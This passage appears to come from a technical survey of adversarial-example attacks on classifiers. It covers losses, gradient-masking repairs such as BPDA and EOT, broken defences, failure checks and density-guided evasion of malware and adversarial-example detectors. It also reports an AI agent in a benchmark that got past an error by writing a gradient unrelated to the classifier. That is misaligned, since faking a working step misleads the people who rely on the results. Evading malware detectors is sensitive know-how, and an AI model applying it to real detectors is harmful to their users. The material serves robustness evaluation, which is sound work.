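The averages cover only successful searches, so the 3.22 for $f_2$ is no sign of quality. (The printed formulas for $f_1$ and $f_5$ contain errors, such as the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so the table describes them only by type.)

Objectives built from probabilities fail because no single weight $c$ suits the whole search. Along the line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. Carlini and Wagner measured a gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example. The search needs a $c$ of around a million to move at all, but once it has moved, that weight is about a million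 times too large and the distance term has almost no effect.

They give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but targeted cross-entropy has a large gradient at the start. A likelier reason for its larger perturbations is that the loss keeps falling after the target class becomes the top prediction, so the search keeps increasing the distance to gain confidence. The logit objective $f_6$ stops falling at zero, which it reaches once the target class has the highest logit.

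### A loss that ignores scale

Logit objectives avoid the softmax, but their size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein showed how much scale can matter with a defended CIFAR-10 network. When they ran PGD with cross-entropy, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work.

Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence on scale:

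$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{m}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $m$ is the margin, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For cat, dog and bus logits of 4, 2 and 1, the loss is $-2/3$, and it is still $-2/3$ for 40, 20 and 10. It lies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and is positive only when the label is wrong.

The loss needs at least three classes. For a targeted search, $z_y - z_t$ replaces $m$, and the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits replaces $z_{(3)}$. Without the change to the denominator, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target third.

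On the 43 defended models in the step-size test, APGD left an average robust accuracy of 48.53% with the DLR loss and 49.46% with the margin loss. The average difference is small, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss hardly mattered for $\ell_2$ budgets.

DLR can also fail. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked a detector whose outputs come from support vector machines. Far from the training data, the detector's scores are all almost equal, so the denominator of DLR is close to zero and the loss saturates. APGD reduced accuracy to 20% with DLR and to 2% with cross-entropy. On another detector, the figures were 68% and 3%. Evaluators should therefore run attacks with both losses.

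### Kinks

A kink is a point where a function is continuous but its slope jumps. For a convex function, any slope between the left-hand and right-hand slopes is a subgradient at the kink. For $|x|$ at zero, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. Software uses one value, usually zero for a ReLU, and the choice seldom matters because the search rarely lands exactly on a kink.

The larger problem is that a step of fixed size keeps jumping over the kink. Minimising $|x|$ from 0.5 with steps of 0.3 gives 0.2, −0.1, 0.2, −0.1 and so on. Subgradient methods therefore shorten the steps over time, and they return the best point visited because individual steps may make the objective worse.

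The distance term can contain a kink even if the network is smooth. The $\ell_\infty$ norm penalises only the largest entry of the perturbation. For $\delta = (0.50, 0.49)$, a gradient step shrinks the first entry and may let the second grow past it. The next step then shrinks the second and may let the first grow. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with $\sum_i (\delta_i - \tau)^+$, which penalises every entry above a threshold $\tau$. Applying this penalty to the absolute values of the entries makes it treat increases and decreases alike. The threshold starts at $\tau = 1$ and is multiplied by 0.9 each time all the entries are below it.

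### Rounding, compression and other discrete steps

Many defences process the image before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression or by reducing the number of brightness levels. Both involve rounding. A rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so its derivative is zero or undefined, and no gradient passes through it.

The standard repair comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real classifier forwards but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function when computing the gradient. If a preprocessor $g$ returns an image close to its input, the identity function will often do:

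$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

For example, let $g$ round a pixel to the nearest 0.25 and let the margin be $0.6 - g(x)$. At $x = 0.5$ the margin is 0.1 and the true derivative is zero. BPDA gives a slope of −1, so the search raises the pixel. With steps of 0.05, the first two leave the margin unchanged. The third reaches 0.65, which rounds to 0.75, and the margin becomes −0.15. A search that stops when the loss doesn't improve would have ended before the third step. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

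The attack is much weaker if it uses the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes, because the search then attacks a different classifier. Athalye and colleagues found this either useless or many times less effective, depending on the defence.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" attacked thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. An earlier attack designed for this encoding reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. BPDA, which replaced each threshold with a clipped straight line when computing gradients, reduced it to 0%. The defenders claimed 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, worse than adversarial training alone.

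The same weakness still appears in new settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression as a defence for AI agents that view web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA.

### Randomness and rough scores

Some classifiers add noise, resize the image at random or switch off random neurons. The gradient from one run then describes a classifier that the next run won't use. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises the average over the random choices $t$, whose gradient is the average of the gradients:

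$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

Averaging over $k$ runs shrinks the error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. If an entry's true slope is 1 and a single run has a standard deviation of 5, one run gives the correct sign about 58% of the time, the average of 25 runs about 84% and the average of 100 runs about 98%. Fewer runs may be enough in practice, because errors also partly cancel over many steps.

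One defence rescaled and padded images at random. Its designers said that a stronger attack, covering more of the random choices, was computationally impossible, and their best attack left 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with expectation over transformation (EOT). They drew new random choices throughout the search, whereas the earlier attack overfitted to a fixed set. They also counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs, so that one lucky draw was not enough.

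Averaging requires a lot of computation when each run is slow. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a detector that first cleans recordings with a generative model. The adaptive attack used 20 steps with eight runs each, or 160 passes through the whole pipeline per recording. The researchers chose these numbers partly to limit computation, and a stronger attack could lower the measured robustness further.

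A score can also be rough without any randomness. For example, the loss $L(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ rises steadily over any distance much larger than 0.01, but its slope, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, has the wrong sign at 47% of points. Averaging the loss over normally distributed shifts in $x$ with standard deviation 0.01 removes the ripple almost completely and leaves a slope of 1. Estimating that slope reliably takes many samples, because the mean of 50 sampled gradients has the correct sign only about 84% of the time.

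Pintor and colleagues used 2,000 samples to smooth the gradient when attacking k-WTA, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. They also ran the attack for more steps and returned the best point it found. Together, these changes lowered robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. APGD without smoothing lowered it to 35% with the cross-entropy loss and 28% with the DLR loss.

Averaging gradients does not help with a rounding step, because the gradients being averaged are all zero. The loss averaged over random shifts of the input does have a slope. For normally distributed shifts $\sigma u$, that slope equals the average of $L(x + \sigma u)\,u/\sigma$, which requires only values of the loss. The query-only searches in a later section build on this formula.

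### Long loops

Some defences run an optimisation loop before classifying, for example to find the closest image that a generative model can produce. The gradient through such a loop is a product of many factors. If each of 200 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows by a factor of about $2 \times 10^8$.

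Reparameterisation avoids the loop. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged, and follows the gradient with respect to $z$. For a defence based on a generator, $h$ can be the generator itself.

### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common these faults were, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradients that the search could not use. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially, within the budgets the defenders had chosen.

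| Defence | Cause | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Discrete step | BPDA | 0% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG | Discrete steps, randomness | BPDA, EOT | 0% |
| Random pruning of neurons | Randomness | EOT with ten runs | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | EOT | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbours | Weak against confident errors | High-confidence examples | 5% |
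| PixelDefend | Long loop | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long loop | BPDA | 55% |

The defences used different datasets and budgets, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. The other two used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their claimed robustness.

### When the replacement gradient misleads

A repaired gradient can also be wrong. The identity function can replace the preprocessor in the gradient calculation only if the preprocessor returns something close to its input. If the preprocessor inverts the image, so that $g(x) = 1 - x$, using the identity gives every component of the gradient the wrong sign, and each step makes the classifier more confident in the right label.

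Leaving part of the defence out of the attack causes a similar failure. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defence that placed JPEG compression in front of a network whose final layer also distorted the gradients. Attacking the network without the compression and then testing the resulting examples on the full system left accuracy at 74% with DeepFool and 51% with the better version of APGD. Applying BPDA to both components and using PGD to find confident errors reduced accuracy to about 1%.

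The 55% for Defense-GAN is also not a reliable measure of its true robustness. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that its generator can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors disrupted that attack. They then attacked the real defence with BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

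A simple test of a replacement gradient is to take a step along it and measure the loss of the complete classifier. The step must be large enough that rounding doesn't erase it. If the step doesn't raise the loss more than random steps of the same length do, the replacement is of little use.

### Kernel width and support vector machines

A score can be smooth and deterministic and still lead the search nowhere. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied support vector machines (SVMs) with a Gaussian kernel. Such a classifier compares the input with selected training examples $x_i$, the support vectors:

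$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_i\|_2^2} + b$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class, $\alpha_i$ is a learned weight, and a larger $\gamma$ makes each bump narrower.

Suppose the nearest support vector of the input's own class is at distance 6 and the nearest one of the other class is at distance 8. At the input, the own-class bump is $e^{28\gamma}$ times as high as the other-class bump, which is 1.3 times for $\gamma = 0.01$, 33 times for $\gamma = 0.125$ and over a million times for $\gamma = 0.5$. When $\gamma$ is large and the bumps are narrow, the gradient therefore points away from the input's own class but contains almost no information about where the other class lies, so the search ends in the flat gap between the two classes.

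The table gives the success rate of gradient descent within 30 steps, for SVMs that tell handwritten 3s from 4s:

| $\gamma$ | Test accuracy | 3 changed to 4 | 4 changed to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

The change can be abrupt. The success rate for turning 1s into 2s fell from 90.1% at $\gamma = 0.1$ to 36.3% at $\gamma = 0.125$. Han and Rubinstein report such a transition in all their experiments, but it was more gradual on a set of emails. The success rate for disguising spam there fell from 41.8% to 13.3% as $\gamma$ rose from 0.2 to 100.

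The transition occurs roughly where $2/\sqrt{\gamma}$ drops below the distance between support vectors of opposite classes. At $\gamma = 0.05$, 61.7% of the support vectors for the digit 3 had a support vector for the digit 4 within $2/\sqrt{\gamma}$, but at $\gamma = 0.125$ only 0.29% did. An evaluator can compute this share before running an attack.

Han and Rubinstein suggest that a suitable $\gamma$ makes SVMs more robust, but their second attack casts doubt on this. For classifiers with several classes, it lowers the quotient $f_1/f_2$ of the two highest class scores instead of $f_1$ alone. When both scores are positive, the step direction is

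$$-\frac{\nabla f_1}{f_1} + \frac{\nabla f_2}{f_2}$$

up to a positive factor. Let $f_1 = 0.9$ with a slope of size 1, and $f_2 = 0.01$ with a slope of size 0.02. The difference $f_1 - f_2$ would give the rival class only 2% of the weight of the current class. In the quotient, the sizes are 1.1 and 2, so the rival's slope dominates and the search heads towards it.

On ten-class MNIST SVMs with $\gamma = 0.5$, gradient descent succeeded on about 24% of images and the quotient attack on 100%, with an average $\ell_1$ perturbation of about 18 for both. The quotient attack also reached 100% for every other tested $\gamma$ between 0.01 and 10. The narrow kernel made gradient descent fail on most images but did not remove the adversarial examples.

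The quotient attack works less well when the second-highest score is negative, because its step then raises both scores. On USPS, another set of digits, it succeeded on 71.2% of images, compared with 38.2% for gradient descent. On a related type of neural network it did slightly worse than gradient descent, at 74.1% against 79.9%. It cannot attack a two-class SVM, because one score is the negative of the other and the quotient is always −1. The next section describes a term that draws the search towards real data, for use in flat regions of two-class detectors, including the neural networks studied by Biggio and colleagues.

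### Checks for a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of its gradients:

- A single step works better than repeated steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients works better than one with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not break every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
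- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Researchers have since used the list of five signs as proof that a defence does not mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues, for defences that inject noise into the network, that the signs don't cover every case. A defence that shows none of them may still have useless gradients.

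Pintor and colleagues turned the diagnosis into six automatic indicators, each with a repair:

| Indicator | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation gives an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average over 100 points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001 | Averaging |
| Silent success | The last point is not adversarial but an earlier one was | Return the best point |
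| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | More steps or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the surrogate but not the target | Include the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

They recommend checking the first two on a small sample before running the attack, because either fault makes a full run pointless. The next three come after the run. The last is for attacks that still fail when the others show no problem. The first test catches only gradients that are exactly zero, so checking their typical size also helps.

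The repairs greatly lowered robust accuracy on defences with known faults. On an ensemble of networks, it fell from 48% to 0% when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of 10. On a detector whose original evaluation had used raw gradients, normalising the gradients and doubling the steps to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 77% to 1%. Each test used only 100 images, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

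The sixth indicator also went off on six stronger models, most of them from RobustBench, for two to ten of the ten images tested. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the evaluations of these models are unreliable. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because getting stuck with an unlimited budget is a warning but doesn't show that the attack missed adversarial examples within 8/255.

### AI agents as evaluators

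*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can diagnose and attack defences without help. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions written for a self-study course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must produce adversarial examples within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its original value.

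The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on the published defences, got 31 of the 51 running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, found a useful single-step attack on 13 and completed a multi-step attack on 11. Most failures to make a defence differentiable came from discrete steps with no obvious smooth replacement. In one case the agent got past the error by writing a gradient for the sum of the pixels, which had nothing to do with the classifier. When a multi-step attack failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found the right repair.

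Part of the difficulty was ordinary software work. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version does not have. The simplified defences were much easier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24.

The later conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports higher rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the figures probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. Trying an agent is also cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the first version, and an evaluator can check the result by running the classifier on the images.

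## Adding a density term to steer the search

A search can fail even when every derivative is correct, because on some two-class detectors the score is flat around the input or slopes towards inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues proposed adding to the objective a density term that rewards inputs lying where real examples of the wanted class (for a malicious file, "benign") are common.

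### Where descent on the score goes wrong

Training constrains a detector's score near the training examples but hardly anywhere else. Biggio and colleagues point out that many scores estimate the probability of a class given the input, and this probability does not indicate how common such inputs are. A search that only lowers the score can therefore move into regions without data.

Where the classifier had no training examples, the search can stop on a flat stretch where the label is still "malicious". The score can also cross zero without any training data to support the change. That second failure matters when the attacker is searching on a surrogate, because the surrogate and the target may well disagree where neither had any examples.

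If the decision boundary encloses the malicious examples, a search can leave in any direction and succeed, but if the boundary encloses the benign examples, most directions miss them.

A detector with one feature shows the problem. Suppose its score has a positive bump at a malicious example at 3 and a negative bump at a benign example at 0:

$$g(x) = e^{-(x-3)^2} - e^{-x^2}$$

The label is "benign" to the left of 1.5, where $g$ is negative. For a malicious input at 4, the slope is −0.74, so descent moves the input to the right, away from the benign example. The score approaches zero but never crosses it.

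### The objective and the algorithm

The modified objective subtracts a density estimate from the score:

$$\min_x\; F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $x^0$ is the original malicious input, $d_{\max}$ is the budget and the $x_i$ are $n$ benign examples. The kernel $k$ puts a bump on each example, and the bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the bumps. Their average is a kernel density estimate (KDE), up to a constant factor. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the density counts relative to the score. Biggio and colleagues call the density term the mimicry term, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic.

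In the one-feature example, let the kernel be $e^{-|x|/2}$, centred on the benign example. With $\lambda = 12$, the density term initially pulls left with a slope of 0.81, which is more than the opposing slope of 0.74. The search climbs over the malicious bump and ends at 0, with a benign label. With $\lambda = 5$, the pull is too weak, so the input drifts right to about 4.6, where the two slopes cancel, and stays malicious.

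The algorithm is gradient descent with steps of a fixed length $t$:

1. Start at the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of $F$ and scale it to length 1.
3. Move a distance $t$ in the opposite direction.
4. If the point has left the budget or broken another limit, project it back.
5. Stop if $F$ fell by less than a small constant $\epsilon$ in this step. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The algorithm printed in the 2013 paper and in the 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues needs two corrections. Its stopping rule is $F(x^{m}) - F(x^{m-1}) < \epsilon$, but every step that lowers $F$ makes this difference negative, so a program that follows the rule stops after its first successful step. The test should be $F(x^{m-1}) - F(x^{m}) < \epsilon$. The program should also return the best point it visited, because the steps never get shorter.

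The other slip is in the gradient of the $\ell_1$ kernel, $e^{-\|x-x_i\|_1/h}$. The correct formula is

$$\nabla k = -\frac{1}{h}\, e^{-\|x-x_i\|_1/h}\; \mathrm{sign}(x - x_i)$$

but both publications print $x - x_i$ without the sign function. Suppose a file differs from a benign example by 40 in one keyword count and by 1 in another. The printed formula pulls 40 times as hard on the first count, whereas the real kernel has the same slope in both. For the $\ell_2$ kernel, which uses the squared distance, the factor $x - x_i$ is right.

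### How hard the term pulls

The gradient of the density term is a sum over the benign examples, multiplied by $\lambda/(nh)$. Biggio and colleagues advise choosing $\lambda$ so that this factor is at least comparable with the range of the score. In their malware experiments, they set $\lambda = 500$ and $h = 10$ and summed over the $n = 50$ nearest benign files, so the factor was 1.

Suppose all 50 of those files are at an $\ell_1$ distance of 30 and have a higher count of some keyword. Each contributes $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$, so their combined pull toward a higher count is about $50 \times 0.05 = 2.5$. The slope of a neural network's sigmoid output is at most a quarter of its logit's slope, and it is close to zero when the output is saturated. The density term alone then determines the search direction.

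With these settings, the density term can outweigh the slope of the classifier's score even when the network is not saturated. One extra keyword would have to change the logit by 10 for the score's slope to reach 2.5. The density term's pull toward benign files weakens quickly with distance, to 0.25 at a distance of 53 and 0.002 at 100, and it partly cancels when those files lie in different directions.

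Step 2 scales the gradient to length 1, so only the ratio between its two parts matters. Where the score's gradient is exactly zero, any positive $\lambda$ produces full-length steps towards the data, provided the density gradient has not also rounded to zero. A practical way to choose $\lambda$ is to compare the lengths of the two gradients at a few starting points, which is more direct than the published advice to compare a factor in a slope with a range of values.

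### Digits and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the term on a linear SVM that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The search could change a "3" by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, at 10 per step. Without the density term, the label changed quickly, but the image hardly resembled a 7. With $\lambda = 10$, the score fell more slowly, and the image ended as a mixture of a 3 and a 7. A linear score is never flat, so the term could only slow the search. They agree that it was not the best choice for this classifier.

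The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, split at random into training and test halves five times. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, with each count capped at 100. The search could raise counts by up to 50 in total but could not lower them. Each detector's threshold was set so that 0.5% of benign files raised a false alarm. The experiment then measured the false negative rate, which is the share of malicious files that the detector missed.

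They attacked each detector both with full knowledge and through surrogates trained on only 100 files. Their results, including one detail from the 2014 chapter, were as follows:

| Detector | Search without the density term | Effect of the term, full knowledge | Effect of the term, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Nearly always succeeded within 5 to 10 added keywords | Fewer successes | Fewer successes |
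| SVM with Gaussian kernel | Succeeded less easily | Clearly more successes | No significant gain |
| Neural network | Stopped after a few steps on most files | Largest gain | Large gain |

The publications plot these results as curves and do not quantify the gains. A test half contains about 250 benign files, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% is only one or two files, and a single unusual file can move the threshold. This could account for small differences in the results, but probably not for the large ones.

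The ban on lowering keyword counts also weakened the density term. If a benign file contains a keyword fewer times than the malicious one, the density gradient points towards a lower count, and projection cancels the move.

These results suggest that the density term helps more by guiding the search where scores are flat than by keeping it away from regions where a surrogate is unreliable. If avoiding unreliable regions were the main benefit, the term should have helped most in attacks through a surrogate. For the Gaussian-kernel SVM, however, it helped when the attacker had full knowledge and made no significant difference with a surrogate. For neural networks, where the search had barely moved without the term, it helped in both settings.

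### Would the logit have served as well?

Part of the gain on neural networks may have come from a fault with a simpler repair. The networks had one hidden layer of sigmoid units and a sigmoid output, and the search descended the output, whose gradient is

$$\nabla g = g(1-g)\sum_k w_k\, \delta_k(1-\delta_k)\, v_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is the output of hidden unit $k$, $v_k$ its input weights and $w_k$ its weight in the logit. Descending the logit removes the saturating factor $g(1-g)$.

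Scaling the gradient to length 1 also removes that factor, unless it has rounded to zero. The search should therefore have kept moving on a saturated output, but the stopping rule would have ended it. At a logit of 20, a step that lowers the logit by 1 changes the output by less than four billionths, far below any ordinary $\epsilon$. If the stopping rule measured the change in the logit instead, the same step would count as progress.

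Using the logit would not help if the hidden units had saturated too, which is plausible with keyword counts of up to 100. If every hidden unit has an input above 20 or below −20, each $\delta_k(1-\delta_k)$ is about two billionths or less, and the logit is as flat as the output. Biggio and colleagues report no search on the logit, so their results don't show which layer flattened the gradient. Four runs would settle this for any given detector, descending the output and the logit, each with and without the density term.

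The Gaussian-kernel SVM is a better argument for the density term, because its score does not pass through a sigmoid. The score's gradient may point away from the benign files, and rescaling the score would not change that direction. The density kernel also has a longer range than the SVM's kernel. If 30 keyword counts differ by one each and the SVM works on raw counts with $\gamma = 1$, the SVM's kernel value is $e^{-30}$, or about $10^{-13}$, while the density kernel with $h = 10$ gives $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05.

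### The density term without the score

Biggio and colleagues also suggest relying on the density term when the score has no usable gradient, as with decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The search would climb the density estimate and use the classifier only to check the label. They left this to future work in 2013, and the 2014 chapter mentions the idea without testing it.

Attacks that imitate benign examples without following a score are closely related to this idea and have had mixed success. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, describes an early attack of this kind that evaded tree-based classifiers with high probability but failed against SVMs with a Gaussian kernel.

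In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov compared imitation with a density-guided search on PDFrate, an online detector. PDFrate uses a random forest of 1,000 decision trees and returns the share of trees that vote "malicious". A forest's score is a step function, so they trained a Gaussian-kernel SVM as a surrogate, ran the search with the density term on the SVM, and scored the results with the forest. They call this attack GD-KDE, for gradient descent and kernel density estimation. They could compute 135 of the 202 features and change 68 of them, 33 of which they could only increase.

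Their other attack, plain mimicry, copies the changeable feature values of a benign file. It tries 30 benign files and keeps the result that a local classifier rates as most benign. All 100 malicious test files came from PDFrate's own training data, and all but three started with a vote of 100%. The table gives the median vote after each attack, for the least and the most that the attacker knew in each case:

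| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Median vote |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | Features | about 42% |
| GD-KDE | Features | about 34% |
| GD-KDE | Features and training data | 29% |
| Mimicry | Features, training data and type of classifier | 28% |

Copying benign files worked well against a random forest, although the local classifier helped to choose among the copies. Also following the surrogate's score gained about eight points when the attacker knew only the features, even though the surrogate, an SVM trained on the attacker's own data, was only 61% accurate on PDFrate's training data. Šrndić and Laskov did not run the search without the density term, so we don't know how much of the gain came from that term.

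The density term also failed to restrict the search to possible files. In the one example the researchers print in detail, the search produced a file size of −426,760 bytes and a version number of −4. They suspect that the score's gradient outweighed the density term in that case. The term penalises unlikely values but does not rule them out, so the search still needs explicit limits on every feature.

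### Starting from a real example instead

A second starting point can largely replace the density term. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, which Biggio co-wrote, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) drop the term and search for the point closest to the original input that the classifier labels benign. Their algorithm lowers the point's score until the classifier labels it benign, then moves it back towards the original input. The attacker runs the algorithm once from the original and once from the nearest example that the classifier labels benign, and keeps the result closer to the original.

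In the one-feature example, the first run drifts off to the right and fails. The second starts at 0, already benign, and moves right until it reaches the boundary at 1.5, a distance of 2.5 from the original. It needs one benign example and has no $\lambda$ or $h$ to tune. (The published algorithm contains the same reversed stopping test, which would end the second run after a single step.)

A search can also combine the two ideas. It uses the density term to move the point across the flat region, and once the label changes, it sets $\lambda$ to zero and reduces the distance.

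### Evading detectors that measure density

Some defences estimate the density of each input and reject those that look unusual. An attack on such a system needs a density term even if the classifier's gradient is perfect, because the input has to both fool the classifier and avoid rejection.

Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). The detector compares the last hidden layer's outputs for an input with those for training images that have the predicted label, and rejects the input if the KDE falls below a threshold. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, such detectors avoid raw pixels because the data form a flatter, more linear surface in a network's late layers, which makes distances easier to work with.

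Carlini and Wagner added a second loss to their usual attack:

$$\min_{x'}\; \|x - x'\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \max(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \epsilon,\; 0)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss for reaching the target class, and $\epsilon$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ over the training images. The new loss is zero once the input looks more typical than half of the training data, so the search does not enlarge the perturbation to make the input even more typical. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example, then starts from it and lowers the combined objective, using a separate value of $c$ for this second step.

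Taking the logarithm improves on the 2013 term because it keeps the slope from vanishing far from the data. With the $\ell_1$ kernel and $h = 10$, if all the benign files lie in one direction, the log-density has a slope of $1/h = 0.1$ per keyword at any distance. The plain density term has a slope of only 0.002 at a distance of 100, even with a weight of 500.

On MNIST the attack evaded the detector, but the average $\ell_2$ perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice the change. To save time, the search used 100 random training images in the density estimate, less than 5% of the total. An attacker with only the 5% of training data that the defender had left out succeeded with equally small perturbations, so steering the search evidently does not require the defender's exact density estimate.

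The detector failed on CIFAR-10 even without a density term in the attack's objective. In 80% of cases, the nearest adversarial example had a higher kernel density estimate (KDE) than the original image.

Training can make it harder for adversarial examples to match the density of normal images. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses a training loss that confines normal images to thin, low-dimensional regions of the last hidden layer, and reports that an attacker with full access then needs larger perturbations to get past a density detector.

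### Are adversarial examples off the distribution?

The case for a density term rests on the assumption that an ordinary search ends away from real data. The evidence for this depends on the attack and where one measures density. *PixelDefend* (2017) reports that adversarial examples lie outside the training distribution and describes a defence that moves images back to regions of higher density. It notes that an earlier statistical study reached the same conclusion, mainly from simple attacks such as FGSM.

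Carlini and Wagner repeated that study's statistical test with their own attack, which makes smaller changes. The test could not distinguish 100 adversarial MNIST images from real ones, and it failed on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images.

They also traced one apparent difference to a quirk of MNIST. The pixels at the border of a digit image are nearly always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks make them slightly positive. A detector that checks for this change works on MNIST, but the same comparison showed no difference on CIFAR-10. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving the border pixels unchanged, without estimating any density.

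The way the detector measures density helps explain the CIFAR-10 result. It measures density among the hidden-layer outputs of the class that the network predicts, and an adversarial example's outputs resemble that class closely enough to change the label. Those outputs can be typical of the class even when the pixels are unusual. An evaluator who asks for "on-distribution" adversarial examples therefore has to specify which density model defines the distribution.

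### Generative models in place of kernels

Generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, now supply the density information for images. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) gives a formula that connects them to the older attacks. It treats adversarial examples as samples from a product of two distributions:

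$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; e^{-c_2 f(x,\,t)}\; \cdot\; e^{-c_1 D(x,\,x^0)}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's loss for the target class $t$, and $D$ is a distance from the original image. The negative logarithm of the product is the familiar weighted sum $c_2 f + c_1 D$, plus a constant. Langevin dynamics draws the samples by repeatedly stepping down the gradient of this sum and adding random noise. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that the original formula covers only targeted attacks.

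The second factor can be any distribution centred on the original image. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) points out that using a generative model as this distribution defines a distance based on meaning instead of pixels. An image with a large change of pose could then be closer to the original than one with visible static. The generative model's log-density serves as the density term.

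The main types of generative model provide the necessary gradient in different ways:

- An energy model is a network whose output $E(x)$ defines a density proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$. The search needs only $\nabla E$, so the unknown constant does not matter.
- A normalising flow is an invertible network that turns random noise $z$ into an image and gives its exact density. An attack can search over $z$, so that every candidate is an output of the flow.
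- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. At a noise level with variance $v$, its noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$ gives $-\hat\epsilon/\sqrt{v}$ as the gradient of the log-density of noisy images.

(Papers on diffusion models call the gradient of the log-density "the score", which has nothing to do with a classifier's score.)

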